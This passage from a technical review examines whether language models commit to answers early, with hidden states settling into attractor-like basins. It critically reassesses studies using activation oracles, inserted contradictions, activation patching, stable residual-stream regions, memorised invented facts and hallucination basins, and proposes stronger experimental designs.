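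In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a single question, in which a user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and made no clear recommendation in the other six. Written reasoning barely helped, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens the rate of wrong answers was at least 85 per cent in every condition. Reasoning had seemed to help in an earlier version of the experiment only because a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off many runs before they gave an answer.

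To look for the answer before the model wrote it, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Its success depended heavily on the wording of the question. Jo checked it on 16 runs that recommended walking, using hidden states that included those of the written recommendation, which should have made the task easy. The oracle found "walk" in 2 runs when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked what the model was recommending, and in 11 when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive. If Jo had asked only the first question, the oracle's failures would have looked like evidence that the hidden states held no answer.

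With the third question, the oracle's reading just before the recommendation was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated texts. Jo treats this as preliminary evidence that the model had already committed to walking, but unrelated texts are a weak baseline because they don't involve a choice between walking and driving. Comparing the car-wash runs with each other is more informative. The reading was "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs where the model went on to recommend walking and in 5 of the 6 where it went on to recommend driving. The readings therefore didn't show which answer the model would give, even immediately before it gave one.

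Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrides it late. That is possible, but six runs are too few to establish it, and the readings did not become significantly more frequent closer to the answer (p = 0.34). A more direct test would be to stop the same runs at successive points and compare the probabilities of "walk" and "drive".

### How accumulating evidence produces the same curve

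If a model favors one answer early and keeps favoring it, two of the four claims set out at the start are true: an observer can predict the answer, and the answer stays the same if nobody interferes. This doesn't show that the answer would survive a disturbance, or that different runs converge on the same states. Testing for convergence requires comparing runs, as the study of search agents did.

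Evidence building up in the text can produce the same curve without any attractor. Suppose each sentence of reasoning adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer, starting from −5. The answer's probability is 12 per cent after three sentences, 88 per cent after seven and more than 99 per cent after ten. Most of the change in probability happens in the middle four sentences, even though every sentence adds the same amount of evidence.

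Scalena and colleagues found a boundary where one rise was several times larger than the next. One decisive sentence would reproduce this pattern, but equal steps would not. If a sentence completes the calculation and raises the log-odds from −3 to 3, the probability jumps from 5 to 95 per cent. It then stays high because the sentence remains in the context that the model processes at every later step.

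Okcu and colleagues found direct evidence that much of the model's preference for a move comes from the text of its reasoning. They combined the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the run that supplied the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the run that supplied the map. Their attempts to redirect the choice by editing hidden states had much less effect.

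They also inserted contradictions at 240 points in the reasoning. Each was a sentence saying that the model should double-check and that the correct move was its current second choice. They then forced an immediate answer. The table covers the 201 cases in which the inserted move differed from the one the model eventually made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Model switched to the inserted move |
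|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of all 240 cases, so the content of the contradiction mattered. Stronger preferences were harder to overturn, but this can happen without a basin of attraction. If each contradiction adds roughly the same amount of evidence, contradictions will overturn weak preferences more often than strong ones. Reversing a preference of 0.95 takes a log-odds shift of at least 2.9, while a shift of 0.85 can be enough to reverse a preference of 0.70.

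The high rate of switching even above 0.95 counts against lock-in at the moment of the test. It doesn't settle whether the eventual move would have changed, because the model couldn't continue reasoning after the contradiction. If it had, it might have checked the map and gone back to its earlier choice. The contradiction is also a strong push because it names the "correct" move, while lock-in by definition requires resistance only to a moderate push.

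A fuller test would insert the contradiction, let the model reason for a few hundred more tokens, and only then ask for the answer. The researcher would draw many continuations from each point, some with the contradiction and some with a neutral sentence, and compare how often the original answer survives. Doing this before and after the measured commitment time would show whether resistance to the contradiction increases there. Runs committed to a wrong answer would be especially informative, because a model that returns to a correct answer may have solved the problem again from the prompt.

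## Disturbing a run to see whether it returns

A contradiction inserted into a model's reasoning changes the text it reads, so a change of answer may come from the text alone. To test whether the hidden states keep the model on an answer, an experimenter has to displace a hidden state without changing the text. Observing undisturbed runs isn't enough, as the toy maps showed.

### How activation patching works

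In the Myanmar example, an experimenter could use activation patching to copy a hidden state from a run that wrote "Naypyidaw" (the source), at the first token of the answer, into the same position and layer of a run that wrote "Yangon" (the target). The model then computes everything above that layer as usual. If the target now ends with Naypyidaw more often than it would have without the patch, the saved state carried something that affects the answer. A weaker patch mixes the two states,

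h' = h_target + α(h_source − h_target),

where α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 replaces the whole state.

Even a full patch leaves much of the target run in place. Suppose the experimenter patches the state of a 28-layer model just after attention in layer 20. By then, layers 0 to 20 have stored keys and values for that position, computed from "Yangon", and later tokens can attend to them. If the model returns to Yangon after the patch, these untouched entries may have brought it back.

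A successful patch also doesn't identify the layer where an answer became fixed. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) tested five models on problems with typos and similar errors. It measured how far the errors moved each layer's state, where restoring the clean state recovered the right output, and where a small trained add-on could compensate for the damage. The three measures did not pick out the same layers.

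### Displacing states between layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts displaced states inside Llama 3.1 8B, an open 32-layer model. They recorded its residual stream on 1,000 texts, found the two directions along which the states varied most, and laid a grid over that plane, typically ten by ten points. They converted each point back into a full state of 4,096 numbers and put it into the model at a chosen layer while the model processed the line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Then they followed the state through the next six layers.

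In the first version of *Transformer Dynamics*, states displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 came back closer to the undisturbed path than those displaced at layer 0, which often ended far from it. States displaced at layer 31 ended even further away, but they had almost no layers left in which to return. The conference version, which describes its result as preliminary, reports that states displaced at layers 0 and 7 were pulled back towards the initial states, while those displaced at later layers moved elsewhere. Layer 7 is the only layer for which both versions report recovery.

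Even there, the plots can't show that the whole state returned. Each grid point specifies two coordinates and sets the other 4,094 to their averages, which removes nearly everything specific to the prompt. A state could rejoin the plotted path without recovering any of that information.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) instead adds a vector to the residual stream and compares the disturbed run with an undisturbed one at each later layer. The cosine between the two states rises back towards 1, but this could happen without any correction, because residual stream vectors get longer with depth and a push of fixed length changes the angle of a longer vector less. The paper's second measure, the part of the difference that lies along the injected vector, is better evidence of correction. It shrinks exponentially, so the network does remove it, although some of the push may have turned into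 other directions.

The paper uses this shrinkage to help explain why vectors injected in late layers don't influence the output. That explanation is doubtful because a late injection passes through fewer layers than an early one and should shrink less.

Neighbouring layers could do some of the correcting. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* finds that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's contribution in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two contributions. Scaling one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. Models learn this behaviour during training; in OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear after 21 per cent.

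A proportional correction removes the same fraction of a push whatever its size, so it can bring states back but can't by itself create a boundary between two basins.

### Stable regions and their edges

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such boundaries. They took two prompts, mixed the states of their last tokens after the first layer, and put the mixture into the run on the first prompt. If A and B are the two states and F is the rest of the network, they measured

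d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|

at 50 values of α from 0 to 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". The output hardly changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

The map tanh(2x) produces the same flat, steep, flat curve. If we start two fifths of the way from its lower attractor to its upper one, at −0.19, four steps bring the state to −0.935, about 1 per cent of the way across. If we start three fifths of the way across, the state ends about 99 per cent of the way. Nearly all the change in the outcome happens in the middle fifth of the starting positions.

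Janiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The earlier tokens always came from the first prompt, so at α = 1 the model processes the second prompt's last token in the first prompt's context. The experiment therefore mostly tests sensitivity to the last token.

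This is the best evidence for basin-like behaviour across layers, because a weak push has little effect and a strong one switches the output. It doesn't establish an attractor, because applying a steep function such as tanh(20x) just once gives almost the same curve. A good text predictor should also ignore small variations in how it encodes a word and respond to a different word, whatever mechanism it uses. Each measurement covers one pass and one prediction, so it doesn't test whether a model keeps to an answer over the next fifty tokens.

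The corrections between neighbouring layers are probably not the main cause of these regions. Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT and Phi models but not in Gemma. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* finds systematic reversals in Gemma but not in GPT or Phi models. However, the Gemma exception may not be general, since *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports flat regions in Gemma-2-9B and five other models.

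They rotated a state towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which a state near the end of the network had moved by a set amount. Some directions represented concepts. They built the one for gender, for example, from the average difference between sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then combined two directions in varying proportions and fitted the pushes needed to reach the set amount with the curve

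|x|^p + |y|^p = 1,

where x and y are the push's two components, each divided by the push needed along that direction alone. If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If p is above 2, a mixture has to be larger than a push along one direction to have the same effect. They found p of about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones.

This effect is small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a push along one of the two directions. Single directions differed far more. By one measure of the response, a push along the most sensitive direction had up to 70 times the effect of a push along the least sensitive. A run that withstands a push in a random direction has therefore passed only a weak test.

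### Regions that attract real states

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, make the strongest claim about attraction across layers. They compared real hidden states with artificial ones that had similar statistics, using Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Real hidden states are vectors that generally get longer as they pass through the layers. Many artificial ones got shorter at first, then gradually began growing at about the same rate as real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as movement into the regions where real states lie.

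Such a drift also changes how we should read the experiments on Llama's grid of displaced states, because a state that moves into the region typical of real text has not necessarily returned to the path of its own prompt. Lock-in concerns that particular path. Artificial states also respond to a push differently from real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial states from components of real ones and found no flat regions around the artificial states.

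To map the regions, Finlayson and colleagues sent circles of states through several layers and measured how far neighbouring points spread apart. Points near real states spread least. When a circle passed through two real states, a band of strong spreading separated them, while two artificial states usually shared one region. The height of the band distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 or higher in every model.

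They call the regions of low spreading "attracting basins", but they measure spreading relative to the surroundings. Points in such a region may still move apart, only more slowly than points elsewhere, so low spreading doesn't show that they converge. Farid found that training makes the layers of Pythia stretch small disturbances more, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

The regions do help to predict behaviour. Adding a fixed vector to states from English text often makes Llama predict Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the vector's strength for each token so that the state landed where spreading was lowest in the next region. With this method, on texts unlike those used for tuning, 6.6 per cent of predictions were not Chinese, compared with 8.2 per cent at the best fixed strength. The paper's summary gives this as a 19 per cent reduction, which is correct in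 relative terms.

In one demonstration, they asked Llama 3 8B Instruct "Why is the sky blue?" and pushed only the first token of its response into a region associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and later tokens also tended to lie in that region. The brief push had a lasting effect, as the attractor account predicts. But the model generated a refusal after the push and computed every later state from that text. Typing the opening words of a refusal into its response could have the same effect.

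### Akarlar's switches between right and wrong answers

Akarlar's experiment addresses commitment across tokens more directly. Its 61 prompts included factual questions, statements with a false premise, and references to people or theories that don't exist. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each prompt 20 times at temperature 0.7, and a program searched the completions for phrases that marked them as right or wrong. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two right and at least two wrong completions.

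Akarlar then patched states between right and wrong runs of the same prompt. Most patches replaced the state at the first generated token in one layer, after which the model wrote freely. Each layer had 24 trials in each direction, three on each of eight prompts. Putting a wrong run's state into a right run produced a wrong answer most often at layer 20, in 87.5 per cent of trials. The reverse patch produced a right answer most often at layer 24, in 33.3 per cent of trials.

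The controls for correction all had lower success rates. When the model started again from the prompt, 10.4 per cent of its answers were right. Patching a wrong run with a right state from a different prompt, or with another wrong state from the same prompt, produced right answers 12.5 per cent of the time. Akarlar concludes that wrong answers occupy a stable basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave, whereas right answers are only metastable.

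The timing evidence adds little to this. Akarlar compared the average next-token probabilities of right and wrong runs using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was necessarily zero before the first draw, and it passed 0.5 at the next step for 23 of 25 prompts. But by then the texts of the two groups usually differed, so any text predictor would show such a jump.

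### The missing baseline

The 33.3 per cent correction rate can be compared with a baseline of 10.4 per cent, but the paper gives no baseline for the 87.5 per cent corruption rate, which would be how often a right run ends wrong without a patch from a wrong one. If the model usually gets these prompts wrong, a new random continuation will look like a corruption much more often than like a correction.

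The appendix gives the outcomes for every layer and for the original samples, from which we can calculate the averages.

| Trials | Ended right | Ended wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs patched with a right state, all layers | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Right runs patched with a wrong state, all layers | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Original samples from the 27 prompts | 32% | 55% | 13% |

The first two rows are almost identical, and the results look like new draws from the same probabilities. Runs that started wrong ended wrong no more often than runs that started right, which is evidence against their being trapped in a basin. Runs that received a right state did not end right more often either, so the patched state does not appear to have decided the answer.

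The corruption rate averaged 68 per cent over the first ten layers and 69 per cent over the last ten. This suggests that the original run and the patch were not exerting opposite influences that cancelled out. If they were, the balance should change with the layer, because a patch at layer 0 alters almost everything the model computes at that token, while one at layer 27 alters almost nothing in the cache.

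The odds in the first two rows are worse than those in the original samples, possibly because of the choice of prompts. The paper doesn't identify the eight prompts used for patching, but a baseline of 10.4 per cent suggests that they were hard for the model. On the eight prompts with the fewest right answers, 16 per cent of the original samples were right and 74 to 81 per cent were wrong, depending on how we break a tie for eighth place. The greater frequency of wrong answers could explain the whole asymmetry if the patching prompts were like these, but would explain only part of it if they were typical.

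Akarlar's own data include something close to the missing baseline. Akarlar patched layer 20 at each step from 0 to 4 and reported a corruption rate of 58 to 67 per cent across all the steps. At step 0, the end of the prompt, correct and incorrect runs have identical states, so the patch replaces a vector with a copy of itself. This patch changes nothing, yet it appears to "corrupt" about six in ten correct runs because the model then writes a new answer.

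A patch between two runs at the first generated token can also do nothing, because the runs may still have the same text and therefore the same states. In the paper's example about the Amazon flowing through Europe, the right and wrong answers both begin with "it", so the runs don't differ until the next token is sampled. The first token is more informative for a question about a capital city, but 20 of the 27 prompts involved false premises or invented subjects.

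### Peaks and repeated measurements

Akarlar tested 28 layers in each direction without correcting for the number of tests, and describes the best-layer results as exploratory. The variation between layers is no larger than we would expect by chance with 24 trials per layer. If the true correction rate were 16 per cent at every layer, at least one of the 28 would reach 33.3 per cent a little over half the time. Likewise, if the true corruption rate were 68 per cent at every layer, at least one would reach 87.5 per cent a little over half the time.

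The nearest thing to a replication is in the paper itself, which gives several results for a patch at layer 20, step 1.

| Part of the paper | Wrong runs corrected | Right runs corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Test of all layers | 20.8% | 87.5% |
| Test of different steps | 29.2% | 58–67% |
| Single-step case of the multi-step test | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Comparison with controls | 33.3% | Not reported |

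The highest corruption rate in the study fell from 21 of 24 trials to 14 of 24 when Akarlar measured it again. The correction rate of 33.3 per cent produces the paper's significant difference from the baseline (p = 0.025). That rate equals the one-step result for layer 24 and the four-step result for layer 20, so it may be mislabelled. Across the other three measurements combined, the patch corrected 15 of 72 wrong runs, compared with 5 of 48 for the baseline, and the difference is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.2).

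The multi-step patches have the same weakness. At layer 20, patching four steps in a row instead of one raised the correction rate from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent, which Akarlar interprets as the effort needed to leave a deep basin. But the rise is only from 3 to 8 of 24 trials and could be chance (p ≈ 0.17). The corruption rate also rose, from 58.3 to 75.0 per cent, although corruption is supposed to need only one patch. Longer patches also copy in states computed from more of the other run's words, so even a real increase would fit the rereading explanation.

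Akarlar also mentions a preliminary experiment that is closer to a test of return. A direction in the residual stream distinguished correct runs from incorrect ones with about 80 per cent accuracy. When Akarlar removed the component along this direction, the model rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. An attractor would produce this recovery, but a model could also rebuild the signal because it kept reading a text that contained the wrong answer.

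### Basins in the prompt

Akarlar proposed that the prompt already selects the relevant basin, based on the probe described in the first section, which predicted error rates across the whole set of prompts but not within categories. Clustering the prompts' hidden states gives this only weak support. The five clusters account for 55 per cent of the variance in error rates, but they largely reproduce the categories Akarlar used to write the prompts. One cluster consists entirely of false-premise prompts, 13 of the 14 in the set.

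The probe's correlation with error rates was 0.776 at its best layer, but it was already 0.62 at the first layer, where states mostly reflect the last word of the prompt. So much of what the probe learned may be how each kind of prompt tends to end.

The cluster with the lowest error rate, labelled "retrieval", also seems to be an artefact. Its six factual prompts match the six questions about US presidents in number and error rate. Of the 120 sampled answers to those questions, the program classed 9 as wrong, 2 as right and the other 109 as neither, so the low error rate doesn't mean that the model retrieved the facts.

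### A stronger version of the experiment

The experimenter should use prompts where the first generated token separates the answers, and check that the states differ before patching them. Patching in either direction needs the same two baselines: unpatched continuations from the same point, and patches from another run with the same answer. A correction rate counts as an effect of the patch only if it exceeds the rate at which unpatched wrong runs turn right, and a corruption rate only if it exceeds the rate at which unpatched right runs turn wrong.

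Researchers should choose the layer on one set of prompts and test it on another. An experiment needs about 150 trials per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 12.5 to 25 per cent, and more if many trials share a prompt. Akarlar recommends at least 100 trials per condition, with layers fixed in advance.

These changes would show whether a patched state affects the answer. Testing whether the change in the states persists without reinforcement from the text also requires the fixed-text design from the first section, in which the patched and unpatched runs might both read the same 50 tokens about Yangon. After each token, the experimenter would make a temporary copy of the run, add "The capital of Myanmar is", and compare the log-odds of "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon". Replacing the cached keys and values at the patched position in every layer would prevent traces of the old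 state from pulling the run back. The experimenter would then vary α, as Janiak and colleagues did within a single pass, and look for a threshold above which "Naypyidaw" remains more likely than "Yangon" after every one of the 50 tokens.

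## Stored facts and concepts as basins

Akarlar's patching experiments used questions that the model may not have learned to answer. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, avoided this uncertainty by teaching a model invented facts. They argue that each learned fact forms a basin among the hidden states, and that a model makes up an answer when a question leads to no basin. Other researchers claim almost the opposite, that false answers result from capture by a basin.

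### Invented identifiers with known codes

Liang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer open model, and 1,600 identifiers such as E000836, each paired with a random five-digit code. They kept the original weights fixed and trained adapters, small add-ons that modify chosen weight matrices. One adapter changed the queries and keys, which determine where each token attends. A second changed the values, which determine what information attention carries. A third changed the feedforward networks, and a fourth changed all of these.

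They trained two versions of each adapter. The first version used a single question template, and every adapter recalled every code in that format, but recall fell to zero when they reworded the question. The second version used 53 templates, some with irrelevant sentences added. To test reading from context, they gave the model a prompt that stated an identifier's code and then asked for it.

| Adapter | One template: reads code from context | 53 templates: recalls code from weights | 53 templates: reads code from context |
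|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 99.5% | 12% | 95% |
| Values | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| Feedforward networks | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 30% | 100% | 0% |

The single-template feedforward adapter often copied the first four digits correctly but got the last one wrong, for example writing 93819 for 93810. The adapter that changed everything sometimes wrote four digits and continued as if they were a street number, as in "1686 Fourth Street".

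Liang and colleagues conclude that feedforward weights create the basins, while attention only steers the state between them. In their results, training the feedforward networks gives the most reliable recall and most impairs the model's ability to read from context. But the feedforward matrices are the largest in each layer, so the feedforward adapter also had the most trainable parameters. The training data never required the model to read a code from its context, so an adapter with enough capacity could learn to ignore the context. Adapter size and training data could therefore explain both results without an attractor.

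When the context and the weights gave the same code, the single-template value adapter scored 53 per cent, down from 92 per cent with the context alone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of competing pulls, because two pulls in the same direction should have helped. Liang and colleagues suggest that both sources pass through the same bottleneck.

### When context and weights disagree

In the conflict condition, the prompt states one code for an identifier and the weights store another. After training on a single template, the model never produced the stored code. After training on 53 templates, its first digit matched the stored code about 77 per cent of the time, but the match rate fell to near chance by the fifth digit.

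The output entropy stayed flat as accuracy fell. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next digits,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

and it is zero when one digit has all the probability. The model was therefore about as sure of its wrong digits as of its right ones.

Liang and colleagues attribute the decline to interference between a basin and the context. Much of it could come from the model rereading its own errors, because each wrong digit becomes part of the input for the next. If each digit were right 77 per cent of the time when all the earlier ones were right, and 10 per cent of the time after an error, the fifth digit would be right 34 per cent of the time. The reported fall is steeper, so something else probably contributes. However, 32 per cent of the answers were correct in a separate set of 50 conflict questions. The whole code can't be right more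 often than its fifth digit, so the two tests must have differed in their prompts, adapters or scoring.

They also compared the hidden states in the conflict condition with those of two reference runs, one that recalled the stored code and one that read the code from the context. With the 53-template feedforward adapter, the states stayed closer to the recall run in every layer and at every digit, even though the model had stopped writing the stored code. This may be only because the conflict and recall runs both used the adapter, while the run that read from the context had it switched off.

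### Codes for identifiers the model never saw

The original model declined to answer when asked about an identifier outside the 1,600. With any adapter active, it confidently made up a code. Liang and colleagues followed the hidden states for 60 such questions as the model wrote its digits. The state moved into a stored basin in 31 cases and did not settle in the other 29. Entropy was lower in the runs that moved into a basin than in those that did not settle (0.16 compared with 0.44, p = 0.019).

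Liang and colleagues illustrate this on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together but can distort distances. Measurements in the full space suggest much less capture. Only 9 of 100 unseen identifiers showed signs of moving towards a stored basin at the first digit, and even these were about 120 units from its centre, compared with about 22 for learned identifiers. They expect the later digits to bring the state closer. If so, the digits in the text could be causing the capture.

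If a basin captures a state, the model should also produce that basin's code. The invented codes matched a memorised code 17 to 21 times as often as expected by chance, but only about 16 per cent of the matches belonged to the nearest identifier. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the other matches to output bias, in which the adapter makes the model likely to write memorised codes wherever the state lies. For example, their feedforward adapter gave the code 95991 for two unseen identifiers.

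It is also unclear whether the model was trained to refuse such questions. According to one appendix, the training data contained no refusals, but another lists 1,000 of them. If the model saw those examples, it made up codes despite being trained to refuse, which would be more surprising.

### Geometric margin

To detect invented answers, Liang and colleagues give each learned fact i a centre mᵢ, which is the average of its final-layer states over several wordings of the question. The geometric margin of a new state h is its distance to the nearest centre,

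δ = min |h − mᵢ|, taken over all i.

The margin is measured just before the model writes the first digit. A low margin means that the state is close to that of a learned fact.

| Type of question | Correct answers | Mean margin | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned identifier, training format | 100% | 22 | 0.00 |
| Learned identifier, new format | 100% | 35 | 0.00 |
| Context and weights disagree | 32% | 102 | 0.11 |
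| Unseen identifier | 0% | 133 | 0.38 |
| Unseen identifier, code in context | 0% | 150 | 0.49 |

Across these 450 questions, the margin separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for entropy. Liang and colleagues emphasise that an entropy threshold strict enough to catch every answer about an unseen identifier would also reject 99.5 per cent of the correct recalls, while a margin threshold that caught them all would reject none. That comparison depends entirely on the most confident wrong answer. Entropy detects most of these errors well, but about 13 per cent of the invented answers have almost no entropy.

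The margin doesn't help much in conflict cases. The nearest centre belonged to the right identifier in 96 per cent of them, even though most of the answers were wrong.

A simpler explanation for the margin's success is that it compares a question with stored examples. The researchers computed a centre for every learned identifier from its own states, but computed none for unseen identifiers. A question about E000836 will therefore be close to the average of other questions about E000836, whether or not the network has an attractor there. A control would be to compute centres for half of the unseen identifiers too. If questions about these were just as close to their own centres, a low margin would only show that the researchers had computed a centre for that identifier.

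The same problem is more serious in the test on natural-language facts. Liang and colleagues asked the unmodified model 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and it got 149 right. The margin separated right from wrong answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy. But they computed centres only for the 149 facts the model got right, so the list of centres already contained the labels that the margin was supposed to predict.

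This procedure could give a perfect score even if the states were random. If the three wordings of each question produced unrelated random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space, the tested wording would be about 0.82 from the average of all three, itself included, and about 1.15 from the average of three other vectors. Every question with its own centre would then have a lower margin than every question without one. The real distances averaged 44.7 and 87.5, a larger ratio than random vectors would give, so different wordings of a question do produce similar final states. This is expected, because the model uses those states to predict the same next word.

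Centres from one kind of fact don't work well on others. With centres for capitals, the AUROC was 0.171 on questions about languages, which is far worse than chance, and 0.528 on continents. A small network that Liang and colleagues trained to predict the margin reached 0.887 on the two subjects together, compared with 0.670 for entropy. Hidden states therefore contain some information about correctness that transfers between subjects, as studies with ordinary probes have also found. The small network doesn't measure the distance to any centre, so its success isn't evidence that basins exist.

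Recall can also be perfect without a low margin. After single-template training, the feedforward adapter recalled all the codes in its training format, but the margin separated learned from unseen identifiers with an AUROC of 0.434, slightly worse than guessing. This may be because the centres average over wordings that this adapter doesn't recognise. With another adapter, the margin separated the identifiers perfectly at layers 29 and 30, but its AUROC fell to 0.725 after the last layer, though recall was still perfect.

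### The scaling law for confident errors

Liang and colleagues also claim that larger models make fewer errors but are confident in a larger share of them. They define C as the share of wrong answers with an entropy below 0.1, and propose that

C = exp(−c/Δ̄),

where Δ̄ is the average logit gap between the two highest-scoring tokens on wrong answers, and c is about 5.9.

Entropy falls below 0.1 when the gap exceeds a cut-off of about 5 in these models. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, the share of gaps above the cut-off is exp(−5/Δ̄). For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA questions, the cut-off was 4.75 and the mean gap was 3.01, so the predicted share of errors that are confident is 21 per cent. The measured share was about 20 per cent.

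The formula fits 21 combinations of model and question set fairly well (r² = 0.88), covering 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters. But it predicts the share of large gaps from the average gap, so it would hold even in a model with no basins. The gaps only roughly follow an exponential distribution, and a statistical test rejected that distribution for two of the three models checked.

C doesn't depend only on model size. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, 9.5 per cent of Falcon3-10B's errors were confident, compared with 11.8 per cent for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The headline estimate, that about 18 per cent of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers are confident errors, also comes from NQ-Open. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives about 7 per cent.

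### Stretching and rotation within a layer

For evidence that basins exist without special training, Liang and colleagues examined how parts of the original model respond to small displacements. Near a given state, a component turns a displacement v into Jv, where J is its matrix of partial slopes. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S, which stretches or shrinks displacements along perpendicular directions, and an antisymmetric part A, which rotates them:

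S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Take the matrix with rows (−0.5, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.3).

| Part | First row | Second row | Effect after adding the original displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0.3) | Multiplies the first component by 0.5 and the second by 1.3 |
| A | (0, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) | Turns every displacement by about 11 degrees |

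A layer adds its output to the existing state, so S alone halves a displacement in the first direction and stretches one in the second by 30 per cent. (Adding A also lengthens displacements by about 2 per cent, so it is a pure rotation only in the limit of very small steps.)

Liang and colleagues call the sum of the squared entries of S the contractive magnitude. It was 25 times larger for the feedforward networks than for the attention components, which they take as confirmation that the feedforward networks shape the basins. But squaring removes the sign. In the example, the total is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Changing −0.5 to 0.5 leaves the total unchanged, although the component now stretches displacements in both directions. A large total therefore shows that the component responds strongly, but not that it contracts displacements.

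They also measure symmetry by the correlation between mirror-image entries of J. The correlation was about 0.59 for the value component, which they liken to retrieval in a Hopfield network, and near zero for the queries and keys. Reversing the sign of every entry of J would leave this correlation unchanged too, so it can't show whether displacements shrink. Finding that out would require the signs of the eigenvalues of S and the combined effect of all the components in a layer.

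### From one layer to the next token

Even if every layer contracted, states might not converge across generated tokens, because each new token starts again at the bottom layer. The final-layer states that Liang and colleagues use for the margin also cannot attract one another directly. Later tokens attend to keys and values computed from the states that enter each layer, and no later token's computation uses the state that leaves the last layer. Changing that final state would affect later hidden states only if it changed the next token, so any convergence among final-layer states across tokens must come from the text or from earlier layers.

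The study comes closest to testing stability when it adds random noise to the embeddings at every digit. When the noise in each component was 1 per cent of a typical embedding's length, the 53-template feedforward adapter made errors in about 6 per cent of trials and the single-template one in about 91 per cent. Across 2,048 components, this noise adds up to about 45 per cent of the embedding's length, so the 53-template adapter is quite robust. But because the noise continues throughout the answer, the test measures how much noise an adapter tolerates and can't show whether the state would return after a disturbance.

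### A basin made of false answers

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, associate the basin with hallucination instead of stored facts. They define a default state at each layer by averaging over prompts that contain almost no information, such as "The" or "Hello". A hallucination basin is a ball around this state. A trajectory that enters the ball is supposed to stay there through the later layers and lose the information in its prompt, so that the model writes fluent text unrelated to the facts.

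The paper's main theorem is that if each layer multiplies the state's distance from the centre by at most α < 1, then after k layers that distance is at most αᵏ times its original value. With α = 0.9, ten layers reduce the distance to at most about 35% of its original value. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that each layer moves the state closer to the centre, which is what would need to be shown.

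Another theorem is meant to show that contraction follows when attention is spread almost evenly over the context. In one layer, a displacement can grow by a factor of at most L(1 + a + b), where L comes from normalisation, a from attention and b from the feedforward network. With L = 0.9 and a = b = 0.1, this bound is 1.08, which allows growth. According to the proof, a suitable radius and entropy threshold will bring the bound below 1, but reducing the radius does not necessarily do so.

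A third theorem conflicts with the measurements. According to the theorem, when a task has n valid answers, the variance of states for true answers is at least C log(n + 1) times the variance for false ones. The ratio of the two variances should therefore be largest for tasks with many valid answers, unless C is smaller for those tasks. The measured ratios were between 1.8 and 10 for questions with one right answer, but only 1.0 to 1.5 for summaries, which can be correct in many ways.

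The experiments also define the basin differently from the theory, with the average state of labelled false answers as its centre instead of the default state. A new state counts as false if it is closer to this average than to the average for true answers. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer for ordinary factual questions from HaluEval and for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

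| Model | HaluEval questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.94 |
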